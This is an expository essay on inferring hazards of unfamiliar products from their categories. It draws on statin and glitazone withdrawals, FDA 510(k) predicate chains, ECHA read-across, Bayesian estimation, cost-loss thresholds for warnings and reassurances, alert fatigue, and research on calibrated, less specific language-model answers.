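Much of the danger came from taking cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, a drug for other blood fats that many patients with high cholesterol also took. Gemfibrozil interferes with an enzyme and a transporter that help clear cerivastatin from the body. In a small study of healthy volunteers, it raised exposure to cerivastatin more than fivefold. Graham and colleagues estimated that about one in ten patients would be hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis in a year of taking cerivastatin with a drug of gemfibrozil's type. The estimate rests on very few cases, but the risk with other statins in such combinations was about 6 in 10,000.

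A model that reasoned about cerivastatin from other statins in 1998 would have identified the hazard but badly underestimated its size. It would have been right to tell a patient that statins can damage muscle and that gemfibrozil increases the risk. It would have been wrong to add that serious muscle damage is very rare, which was true of statins as a class but not of cerivastatin. Inferring from a category that a hazard exists is much more reliable than inferring that the hazard is small.

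The number of earlier drugs matters as well. An old rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next member of a group will be an exception:

P(next is an exception) = (exceptions so far + 1) / (members so far + 2)

With five earlier statins and no exceptions, the rule gives a 1 in 7 chance that the next statin will be an exception. The true chance was probably lower, because the rule assumes no prior knowledge of how common exceptions are, and a pharmacologist would have some. Even so, five drugs are only five examples, however many millions of people have taken them. As more patients take atorvastatin, we become more certain about that drug but learn much less about the next statin.

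Withdrawals also make a class look more uniform than it is. Cerivastatin is no longer on sale, so the statins people take today are the ones that turned out to be safe enough. A new statin has not yet gone through that selection.

### Troglitazone

Troglitazone led to the opposite problem, because the first drug of its class on the US market was also the dangerous one. The FDA approved it in January 1997 to treat type 2 diabetes. Like other glitazones, it makes the body more sensitive to insulin.

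In trials before approval, 1.9 percent of patients on troglitazone had blood levels of a liver enzyme more than three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6 percent on placebo. This was a warning sign, because the enzyme leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged. After approval, the FDA received 94 reports of liver failure, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in March 2000.

Two later glitazones, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, had reached the market in 1999. Only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of patients in their trials had such high enzyme levels, about the same as with placebo. The early labels still recommended a liver test every two months for the first year. This was a sensible use of the category while regulators had little experience with the new drugs. The FDA relaxed the recommendation as evidence accumulated.

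Nobody has fully explained the difference, but there were reasons to suspect one. Patients took hundreds of milligrams of troglitazone a day, compared with 4 to 8 milligrams of rosiglitazone, so the liver had far more of it to process. Troglitazone also has a part that resembles vitamin E, which the other two drugs lack, and the body can turn that part into reactive substances.

The glitazones shared other hazards. Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone both make the body retain fluid through the receptor they act on, which can cause or worsen heart failure. In 2007, the FDA put its most prominent type of warning about heart failure on both drugs. Concern about heart attacks, however, centered on rosiglitazone. The FDA restricted its use in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Similarity among the glitazones therefore depends on the hazard. They share the risk of heart failure because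 it comes from the way they work, but they don't share the risk of liver failure.

### Devices and their predicates

Most medical devices enter the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. More than 3,000 devices a year take this route, according to Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*.

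According to FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the legally marketed device it is compared with. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A significant change in materials, design or energy source counts as a difference. Under a similar test, a gasoline generator could not serve as the predicate for a battery power station, because their energy sources raise different safety questions.

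A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier predicate, and so on back to devices sold before 28 May 1976. Equivalence can weaken along such a chain. If each comparison had a 5 percent chance of missing a difference that matters for safety, ten comparisons would have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes research that traced vaginal and surgical meshes through a network of equivalence claims. Pelvic mesh became one of the best-known cases of injury from devices that reached the market this way.

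The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA itself has removed it from the market or a court has found it to be adulterated or misbranded. But most recalls are voluntary actions by the manufacturer, so a recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, published in *JAMA*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices that were authorized through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

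The researchers started from devices that had already failed, so the 44 percent figure doesn't measure how often devices with recalled predicates fail. A better measure comes from 265 newer devices that used 104 of the 156 as predicates. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices with matched predicates that had not been recalled (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

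The absolute risk may still be low. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports a 0.9 percent chance of a Class I recall within nine years for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. If the matched devices had about that risk, a recalled predicate would raise it to nearly 6 percent. The rate also depends on the kind of device. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found only 11 Class I recalls among 3,194 devices.

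MedTech Dive reports that in a companion study of a much larger set of devices, those that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates, whose faults have had more time to appear, were less likely to be recalled, even though an old comparison might seem like a bad one.

### Objections and stalled reform

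Eric Henry, who advises device companies at a law firm, was not alarmed by these results. He told Schmitt that a recall often means only a correction, that manufacturers usually fix the fault, and that a later design change may have caused the recall. These are good reasons not to reject every device with a recalled predicate, but they don't explain a sixfold difference in the most serious recalls. Part of that difference could arise because some kinds of device are recalled often, if the matching didn't fully account for this.

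Devices judged on their own evidence are also recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with full premarket approval, which requires much more evidence, were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for Class I recalls. The most likely explanation is that full approval is for the riskiest devices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review route.

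In September 2023, the FDA proposed four practices for choosing a predicate. Manufacturers should prefer one that:

1. reached the market on the basis of well-established test methods;
2. has continued to perform safely in use;
3. has no unresolved safety problems in its use or design;
4. has had no recall related to its design.

If the only suitable predicate has a known problem, the manufacturer should explain how the new device deals with it. For example, if an older infusion pump has a record of battery failures, the manufacturer should choose another pump for comparison or, if no other is suitable, show what it has done about the battery.

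These draft recommendations have no legal force. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the draft as "under construction". *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device maker Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed asked the FDA in late 2025 to withdraw the draft, arguing that it went beyond the law and would make reviews less predictable. The agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 are guidance on AI devices and surgical robots, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that stopping the use of recalled predicates would take an act of Congress anyway.

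### Read-across for chemicals

The most explicit rules concern chemicals. Companies that make or import chemicals in the European Union must submit safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), but testing every substance for every hazard would require a very large number of animals. The law therefore allows *read-across*, predicting a property of an untested chemical, the *target*, from tests of similar chemicals, the *sources*. The properties of the target and sources must be "likely to be similar or follow a regular pattern" because of their structural similarity.

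ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework* (2017) sets out how the agency's experts should judge such a prediction. Besides showing that the chemicals are structurally similar, the company has to explain why that similarity allows a prediction of the property in question, and support the explanation with data. It has to do this separately for each property, so a good case on skin irritation doesn't support a claim about cancer or fertility.

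The framework distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The target and the source may turn into the same substance in the body or the environment, or they may remain different substances but have the same type of effect. A company can compare the target with one or a few sources, or place it in a larger group. If it uses a group, it also has to establish whether the strength of the effect stays about the same or varies among members. These distinctions give six scenarios, each with its own questions for the expert.

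Hexane, a solvent in some glues and degreasers, shows why the explanation matters. The body turns it into 2,5-hexanedione, which damages the nerves in the arms and legs, and long exposure can leave workers weak and numb. Pentane and heptane don't produce this substance, though they look and behave much like hexane and differ from its six-carbon chain by only one carbon atom each, with five and seven. Someone who knew only those two might well expect hexane to have much the same effects.

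The body also turns methyl n-butyl ketone, a solvent from a different chemical family, into 2,5-hexanedione. This ketone caused an outbreak of nerve damage at a fabric plant in Ohio in 1973. It is hexane's closest match for judging this hazard, although pentane and heptane are still the closest for fire risk because they, like hexane, evaporate easily and burn.

The company also has to explain what remains uncertain, such as an impurity found in the target but not the source, or a test shorter than the one required. ECHA's experts grade each part of the argument on a scale from "not acceptable" to "acceptable with high confidence". The European Food Safety Authority's 2025 guidance on read-across also makes assessing uncertainty a separate step. If too much is uncertain for the decision, the company may need to do the test after all.

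### Rules a model could adopt

A model can't run ECHA's procedure whenever someone asks about a new degreaser, but it could follow a shorter version:

1. Name the property before choosing the category. The suicide warning grouped drugs by what patients took them for, when the way they act in the body was a better guide.
2. Give a reason why the property should carry over, and do this separately for each property. Fluid retention comes from the way glitazones work, while troglitazone's liver damage probably came from something peculiar to troglitazone.
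3. Look for differences that could matter for that property, such as a much higher dose, an extra ingredient, another energy source or a combination with another drug.
4. Compare the product directly with well-known ones. A chain of resemblances can end far from where it began.
5. Include the members of the category that failed. If a close relative has had a serious design recall, mention what went wrong and suggest checking whether the new product has the same part.
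6. Keep the existence of a hazard apart from its size. The category often supports the first and seldom an exact figure for the second.
7. Make clear whether a statement is about the product or its category, and what could make it wrong.

Suppose a user asks about a GLP-1 drug launched last month. The model can answer that drugs of this type commonly cause nausea, because they slow stomach emptying and act on the brain's control of appetite. If it has information about the November decision, it can add that US labels for the class warn of a rare loss of vision and that sudden vision loss needs urgent care. It should not infer the new drug's dose from semaglutide's, or promise that the new drug is as safe.

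The fifth rule should be applied with restraint, because nearly every category includes a product that has been recalled. The device studies support paying attention to serious design faults in a closely related product, but not to a misprinted label on a distantly related one.

### Where the comparison with regulators breaks down

Regulators rarely rely on the category alone. By the time the FDA decides on a new drug, it has trial results for that drug. A device maker has to describe its device in detail and often submit test results. ECHA's experts know the chemical structure of the substance under review and usually have some test results for it, so they use read-across only to fill a few gaps in the data. A model may have only a brand name and one sentence from the user, so it should express less confidence than a regulator would when using the same method.

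In read-across, the missing test may never have been done, but when a model lacks the dose of a new drug, that dose is printed on the label and the pharmacist has it. A prediction that would be reasonable for ECHA can therefore be careless for a model, because the user could find the actual answer in a minute.

Regulators can also require a company to do more tests, and can change their minds when reports of harm come in. The FDA's class-wide warning about NAION did reach the labels, though more than two years after the first study. A model without a search tool gets no such reports, so it may give the same mistaken reassurance to thousands of people even if some of them come to harm.

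A user may tell the model something that a regulator writing a label for everyone can't know, such as that they already take gemfibrozil or have lost vision in one eye before. The product's category may then be enough for a specific and urgent warning, even though the model has never come across the product's name.

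## Choosing between a warning, a reassurance and neither

A user wants to leave an electric heater on in a room with a large dog. The model doesn't know the brand, but it has learned about 20 other heaters, all of which switch off when they tip over. It has to estimate how likely this heater is to do the same, and then decide whether that is likely enough for the user to rely on.

### Estimating a property from known products

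Let θ be the unknown share of heaters that have the switch. Before looking at any heaters, we give each possible value of θ a weight proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

where a and b are positive numbers that express what we expect. Statisticians call this a *beta distribution*, and an expectation held before seeing the data a *prior*. For a given θ, the chance that k particular heaters out of n have the switch and the rest don't is θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). By Bayes' rule, we multiply the two to get the new weights:

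θ^(a+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−k−1)

These have the same form as the old ones, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The average of θ under the old weights was a / (a + b), so under the new ones it is

P(next heater has the switch) = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

In effect, we add *a* imaginary heaters with the switch and *b* without it to the real ones. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every value of θ as equally likely and produces Laplace's rule, which gave a 1 in 7 chance that a sixth statin would be exceptional. If 20 out of 20 heaters have the switch, the estimated chance that the next one has it is 21/22, or 95 percent. If 12 out of 20 have it, the estimate is 13/22, or 59 percent.

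The formula treats the known heaters as a random sample, which they seldom are. If the 20 heaters came from four factories that each fit the same switch to everything they make, they would count as about four examples, and the estimate would fall to 5/6, or 83 percent.

A language model doesn't normally do this calculation before it answers. The formula is more useful for checking whether the model's stated confidence is reasonable.

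### Learning how uniform a category is

With only a few known products, the choice of a and b matters a great deal. Suppose the model has learned about three heaters, all with the switch:

| Prior | What it expects | Estimate after 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.1 | Nearly all heaters have the switch, or nearly none do | 3.1/3.2 = 97% |
| a = b = 1 | Any share is equally likely | 4/5 = 80% |
| a = b = 10 | About half of heaters have it | 13/23 = 57% |

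Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) showed in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* how a learner could get the right prior from experience. They used Goodman's bags of marbles again and rewrote the prior in terms of two other numbers, α and β. The average share of black marbles across all the bags is β, while α is small if each bag is nearly all one color and large if every bag holds a similar mixture. The numbers in the formula are then a = α × β and b = α × (1 − β). The learner starts with only a weak expectation about α and β and estimates both from the bags it has seen.

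In one simulation, the learner got data on 20 bags of marbles, 10 all black and 10 all white. After a single black marble from a new bag, it predicted that 99 percent of that bag was black. A simpler learner with fixed values of α and β predicted only 75 percent, because it could not apply anything from the earlier bags to the new one. When the earlier bags were mixed, with about a quarter of all marbles black, the first learner still predicted mostly white marbles in the new bag after drawing a black one.

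A model should therefore use a different prior for each property of a product, with a small α for carbon monoxide in the exhaust and a large α for running time.

Kemp and colleagues also calculated which samples are best for learning whether bags are uniform. A learner that can see 64 marbles in total learns most from two marbles out of each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags doesn't help, because a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed. If language models learn in a similar way, text that compares at least two products in each of many categories should teach them more about which properties stay constant than a long text about one category. This is only a hypothesis, since Kemp and colleagues modeled an ideal learner.

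Expecting uniformity can also be a mistake. With a = b = 0.1, the chance that the sixth statin is an exception, after five that were not, is 0.1/5.2, or about 2 percent. The sixth, cerivastatin, was an exception.

### Adding doubt about the category

So far the product's category has been certain. If it isn't, the estimate has to cover the rival category too:

P(hazard) = P(category) × P(hazard | category) + P(rival) × P(hazard | rival)

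Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent chance that a device burns fuel, and a 99 percent chance that a fuel-burning device gives off dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide. If the only alternative is a battery unit, which gives off none, the overall chance of this hazard is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0, or about 89 percent. If the alternative were instead a category in which half the products had the hazard, the chance would be about 94 percent.

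If the rival category lacks the hazard, learning more about fuel-burning devices cannot raise the estimate above 90 percent. Only evidence of which category the product belongs to, such as a fuel tank in a photograph, can do that.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a simple way to turn a probability into a decision, and Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. If the villagers respond to the boy's cry, they lose some working time, at a cost C, whether or not there is a wolf. If they don't respond and there is a wolf, they lose sheep worth L. When the probability of a wolf is p, the expected costs are

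warning: C

no warning: p × L

A warning is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C:

p > C / L

A warning is justified when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of a needless warning divided by the harm a warning averts. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, Roulston and Smith put the cost at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10) and the harm at $600 (three sheep at $200). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 percent likely, even though up to 90 percent of his warnings could then be false alarms.

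Doctors use a closely related rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer developed it in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a warning, B is L − C, because people who heed it avoid the loss but still bear the burden of the precaution, and H is C. Substituting these values gives C / L again.

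We can now work through the case of the user with a machine in a garage. Suppose a wet walk across the yard is as bad for this user as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and that running a fuel-burning generator in the garage has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. Then

C / L = (1/100,000) / (1/100) = 0.1 percent

These figures are invented, but they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the advice, because the estimate of 89 percent is so far above the threshold.

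The rule also resolves the earlier case in which a user's mention of a solar panel left a 6 percent chance that the "generator" burned fuel, which is still 60 times the threshold. However, an instruction to put the machine outside could ruin a battery unit in the rain, so a needless warning would do more harm than just making the user walk through the rain. The model can avoid most of that harm with a conditional warning to keep the machine out of the garage if it has a fuel tank or an exhaust. The owner of a battery unit can see at once that this doesn't apply.

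Djulbegovic and colleagues describe an easy mistake with this rule, counting the same outcome twice. In the garage example, p is the probability that the machine gives off the gas, and the 1 in 100 chance of death is part of L. If someone took p to be the probability that a person dies and still included the 1 in 100 in L, the expected harm would be a hundred times too small. The 6 percent case would then fall below the threshold, and the user would get no warning.

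The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles. Djulbegovic and colleagues also include the patient's values, and users differ in the same way. C is much higher for someone who can't lift the generator than for someone who can wheel it outside.

A model should look for the least burdensome precaution that works. Telling a patient to stop a new statin because it might damage muscle could do harm if the drug is protecting them from a heart attack. Advice to call a doctor about severe muscle pain or dark urine has almost no downside, so a much lower probability of muscle damage justifies it.

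### Why a reassurance needs more evidence

A reassurance encourages the user to skip the precaution. It makes sense only if the expected harm, p × L, is smaller than the cost C that the user saves. The probability that the product is safe therefore has to satisfy

P(safe) > 1 − C / L

When the possible harm is large compared with the cost of the precaution, C / L is small, so a model can justify a warning with very little evidence of danger but must be nearly certain of safety to justify a reassurance. In the garage, a 0.1 percent chance of the hazard is enough for a warning, while a reassurance requires a 99.9 percent chance of no hazard.

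Suppose turning the heater off whenever the dog is alone in the room is as bad for the user as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fire, and that leaving on a heater without the switch carries a 1 in 50 chance of one. The threshold for the chance that the switch is missing is then (1/10,000) / (1/50), or 0.5 percent. The estimate from 20 switches in 20 heaters left a 4.5 percent chance that this heater has no switch. That is nine times the threshold, so the model shouldn't tell the user to rely on the switch, even though it very probably exists. With the same prior, the model would need about 200 heaters, all with the switch, to reach the threshold.

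With the prior that expects uniform categories (a = b = 0.1), the chance of a missing switch is 0.1/20.2, just under 0.5 percent, and the reassurance barely passes. The 20 heaters are the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because the priors do. Even a 1 percent chance that the switch is there but doesn't work, like the shut-offs on the A-iPower generators, would reverse the decision again. A warning in the garage depends much less on such details, because the estimate is hundreds of times higher than the threshold.

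A general reassurance also has to cover every hazard, while a warning needs only one serious hazard to justify it. If ten independent hazards each have a 1 percent chance of being present in a product, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. A model can often use the category to rule out a particular danger, but it can rarely infer that the product is safe.

Suppose someone asks whether an unfamiliar reading lamp that runs on two AA batteries could give off carbon monoxide in a tent. The lamp burns nothing, so the model can say no. The only real doubt is whether the user described the lamp correctly, and few people would mistake a gas lantern for a battery lamp. The reassurance is useful because a worried camper might otherwise sit in the dark. It doesn't cover other faults, such as leaking batteries.

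A third choice, besides a warning or a reassurance, is to check first. When a diagnostic test is available, Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests before deciding in between. The heater falls between the thresholds if the manual is within reach, because a minute's reading can show whether it has a switch. The garage is above the upper threshold, because almost any check would delay the warning too long.

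All these calculations minimize the average loss, but some people reasonably care more about avoiding a disaster. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compared the two aims for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. To minimize the average loss, the forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of the days without the hazard, compared with about 23 percent to minimize the risk of very large losses over a month.

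Stephenson treats the days as independent and notes that dependence between them would generally make total losses more variable. An AI model's mistakes are similarly dependent because it can repeat one mistaken reassurance to many users. This is a reason to lean further towards warnings.

### When people stop heeding warnings

A model that followed the rule literally could warn about almost everything. Suppose none of 20 known heaters has a certain deadly fault. With a = b = 1, the formula still gives a 1/22 chance, or 4.5 percent, that the next one does, far above a threshold of 0.1 percent. Part of the problem is that deadly faults are much rarer than this prior implies, so a model should start from how often they occur in household products generally. But even with good estimates, many small hazards would exceed a very low threshold.

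Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016) argue in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* that US product warnings fail to distinguish serious risks from mild ones, and that people learn to ignore warnings altogether because mild risks are far more common. One of their examples is California's Proposition 65, the law behind the state's many notices about chemicals that can cause cancer.

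Roulston and Smith added this effect to their own rule. In their calculation, people heed fewer warnings when forecasters warn at lower probabilities:

share who heed a warning = threshold^λ

When λ is 0, everyone heeds every warning. When λ is 0.2, about 40 percent of people heed warnings that forecasters issue at a 1 percent threshold, and about 79 percent heed them at a 30 percent threshold. For a cost-loss ratio of 1 percent and forecasts spread almost evenly over all probabilities, the best threshold was about 30 percent instead of 1 percent, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. When λ was 1 and the precaution was very cheap, the best threshold was 58 percent. But when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5 percent.

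The formula for how people respond is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood. Evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to report acting. But a 2009 study by Simmons and Sutter, which the paper cites, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms.

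Medical software is a closer comparison, because its warnings appear in the middle of other work, as a chatbot's do. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed more than a million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10 percent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

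However, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and clinicians with more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. This suggests that crowding and repetition reduce acceptance more than long exposure does. The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Clinicians can also be right to dismiss a reminder. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions that they may do so because it is a duplicate or because they know of an exception, rather than because of fatigue.

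There is less evidence on chatbots. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI disclaimers often appear regardless of topic or risk, so users may start to ignore them. Some users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested risk warnings for people using ChatGPT and Claude, recommends prioritizing serious concerns and limiting repetition. It also notes that only longer trials can show whether people keep paying attention once the warnings become familiar.

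The objection is strong enough to change the rule. A warning can cost more than the precaution it recommends, because it may draw attention away from other warnings. If A is the harm from that lost attention, the model should warn when

p > (C + A) / L

A can be large, as in the garage example. With an 89 percent chance of the gas and a 1 in 100 chance of death, the warning averts a 0.89 percent risk of death if the user heeds it. If adding a tip about hot surfaces lowers the chance that the user heeds the main warning from 90 to 80 percent, it adds a 0.089 percent risk of death, or about 1 in 1,100. That is 89 times as bad as the wet walk, and the tip is very unlikely to prevent that much harm.

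A model should therefore rank the possible warnings by expected harm, give the largest first and leave out those that add little. It should include the garage warning in any case, since 89 percent is above even the 58 percent threshold. The 6 percent case would not pass that threshold as a flat instruction, but the conditional form helps here too, because it doesn't give a user with a battery unit a false alarm to resent.

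### One product, many categories

The estimates so far assume that we know which group of products to count. The user's portable generator is also a cheap import and was launched this year. Suppose 40 percent of portable generators have a shut-off sensor, but 80 percent of those launched this year do, and only 20 percent of cheap imports. Even if all three rates are correct, they don't determine the rate for cheap imports launched this year.

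Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Many regard it as a problem for defining probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it also affect other interpretations, including probability as a degree of belief. So a model can't avoid the problem by describing 40 percent as its own level of confidence.

The model could use the narrowest group that fits the product, but narrow groups contain few known products. Suppose it knows of only three cheap imports launched this year, two of which have the sensor. The formula can combine these examples with the rate for a wider group, which serves as β. With α = 5 and the rate for all portable generators, a is 2 and b is 3, so the estimate is (2 + 2)/(5 + 3), or 50 percent. The estimate is 75 percent with the rate for this year's launches and 38 percent with the rate for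 cheap imports. The three examples have narrowed the range of estimates from 20–80 percent to 38–75 percent, but the model still has to choose a wider group.

The choice of group often makes no difference to the advice. A probability anywhere from 20 to 80 percent is far too low for someone to rely on a sensor in the garage. A gasoline engine also gives off carbon monoxide whether the model counts the machine as an import, a new launch or a portable generator. A model can check whether the choice matters by making the decision separately for each plausible group. If the decision is always the same, the model doesn't need to settle which group is right.

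The choice of category matters when the rates fall on both sides of the threshold. A new drug for weight loss may belong both with older weight-loss medicines, some of which had psychiatric side effects, and with GLP-1 drugs, for which the FDA found no increase in suicidal thoughts. If the model has information on how the drug works, it has a reason to prefer one group. Without that information, it has no good basis for warning that the drug causes suicidal thoughts or for promising that it doesn't. It can tell the user that the answer depends on the type of drug, which the leaflet should give, and suggest telling their doctor about any change in mood.

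## Choosing how specific the answer should be

The user with the generator also asks how long it will run on a full tank. A less specific answer, such as "several hours", avoids both making up a figure and saying only "I don't know". To be useful, the reply should state what is generally true of generators and then note that the exact running time of this one is unknown.

"Nine hours" can be made less specific as "several hours", but a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a product has a shut-off sensor, has no useful coarser version. For a fact like this, the model can only answer that some products in the category have the feature and that it has no information on this one. Most of the research concerns dates, places and names, which are easier to make coarser.

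### Scoring answers at several levels of detail

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. An ordinary test would mark each answer wrong, which would hide the correct year.

The researchers therefore built a test of 12,452 questions, most with several correct answers ordered from finest to coarsest. For one actress's birthplace, these are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A reply is accurate if it matches any of them, and it earns less credit the further down the list the match is:

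informativeness = e^(−λ × (i − 1))

Here i is the position of the matching answer and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, the credits for the three birthplaces are 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

They also tested DRAG, a way to produce coarser answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step outputs what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For example, the three dates for Bils would become "1958".

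Google's PaLM 2-M normally got about half the questions wrong. Prompts that allowed it to abstain cut the errors to between 35 and 37 percent, and so did DRAG. But with those prompts, the model could abstain on as many as 20 percent of the questions and give a correct but coarser answer to only 5 percent. With DRAG, it abstained on 7 percent and gave a correct but coarser answer to 20 percent. For the larger PaLM 2-L, accuracy with DRAG leveled off for obscure subjects instead of falling steeply, which suggests that the model had some coarse information even about rare things.

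Yona and colleagues caution that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian. Such guesses are a flaw in a test of what the model has learned about the person. But a similar guess about a new drug can help the user, as long as the reply makes clear that the guess is based on the drug's name.

### Coarser answers with a guaranteed error rate

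DRAG gives no control over how often the final answers are wrong. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, let the developer set a limit on errors and then make the answers vaguer until they meet it:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing and count each group.
3. Start with the most common answer and add the others step by step, those closest in meaning first.
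4. At each step, have another model write a single claim that fits all the answers included so far and none of the rest.
5. Use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 answers a claim has to cover.

If nine hours were the most common running time for a generator, the method might then widen its answer to "between eight and ten hours".

The guarantee comes from the fifth step. Let λ be the number of answers that a claim must cover, and R(λ) the share of the resulting claims that are wrong. The developer chooses a limit ε for this share and a small probability α. The method then looks for a λ such that

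P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the error limit is 20 percent and the developer has 1,000 questions with known answers. When claims must cover at least 50 of the 100 answers, 190 claims are wrong. That is below 200, but it could easily happen by luck if the true error rate were slightly above 20 percent, so 50 fails the test. When claims must cover at least 60 answers, 150 are wrong. That would be very unlikely if the true rate were above 20 percent, so 60 passes. The developer uses the smallest λ that passes because it keeps the most detail.

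Jiang and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on two collections of factual questions. In both, the error rate on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, a test written to be hard for GPT-4, Llama's vaguer answers were right more often than those of GPT-4o, which scores 38.2 percent. The comparison favors Llama because a vague answer is easier to get right.

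The guarantee covers whether an answer is true, but not whether it is useful. The graders accepted any answer consistent with the correct one, so "Somebody wrote it" would pass as a reply to "Who wrote *The Great Gatsby*?" Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to do the rewriting directly. When they asked for a somewhat confident answer about Miguel Díaz's birth date, it reduced 8 May 1994 to the year. When they asked for more confidence, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". A developer who judged the model only by its error rate might not notice that an answer like that is useless.

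The guarantee also holds only on average, over questions like those used to choose λ. If a developer chose λ using well-known generators, the guarantee would not cover generators launched after the training cutoff. The model's 100 answers about those might agree just as often but be wrong more often.

### Editing a longer reply claim by claim

A reply about a generator usually contains several claims. Two methods from 2026 split a draft into single claims, score each one, and then keep it, replace it with a less specific version, or leave it out.

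In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a program to edit drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that contained 11,705 claims. Editing raised the share of claims supported by evidence from 92.3 to 98.7 percent and kept 94 percent of the detail. When the program could only accept or withhold a whole reply, it kept 63 percent of the detail.

Most of this gain came from deleting doubtful claims. Deletion alone also brought the share of supported claims to almost 99 percent and kept 92 percent of the detail. The researchers count a coarser claim as 0.6 of a detailed one, so their totals imply that the program replaced only about 260 claims with coarser versions. A strong model writing about well-covered subjects evidently doesn't often need to be vaguer.

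Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found a larger benefit over deletion. They compared the error rates of the two methods across different amounts of retained information. Averaged over five models, coarser claims lowered the error measure by 21 percent on biographies and 13 percent on questions about other subjects. They measured information by how much a claim narrows the possibilities:

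information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind)

In a database of 12.4 million people, "born in London" fits about 20,000 and scores 0.39, while "born in England" scores 0.28.

This measure would be a poor guide for safety advice. Every fuel-burning generator emits carbon monoxide, so stating this doesn't distinguish one from another and scores zero. An exact running time would score much higher. A program designed to keep the most information for a given error rate could drop the carbon monoxide warning, which might save the user's life, so it would need a separate rule to protect warnings.

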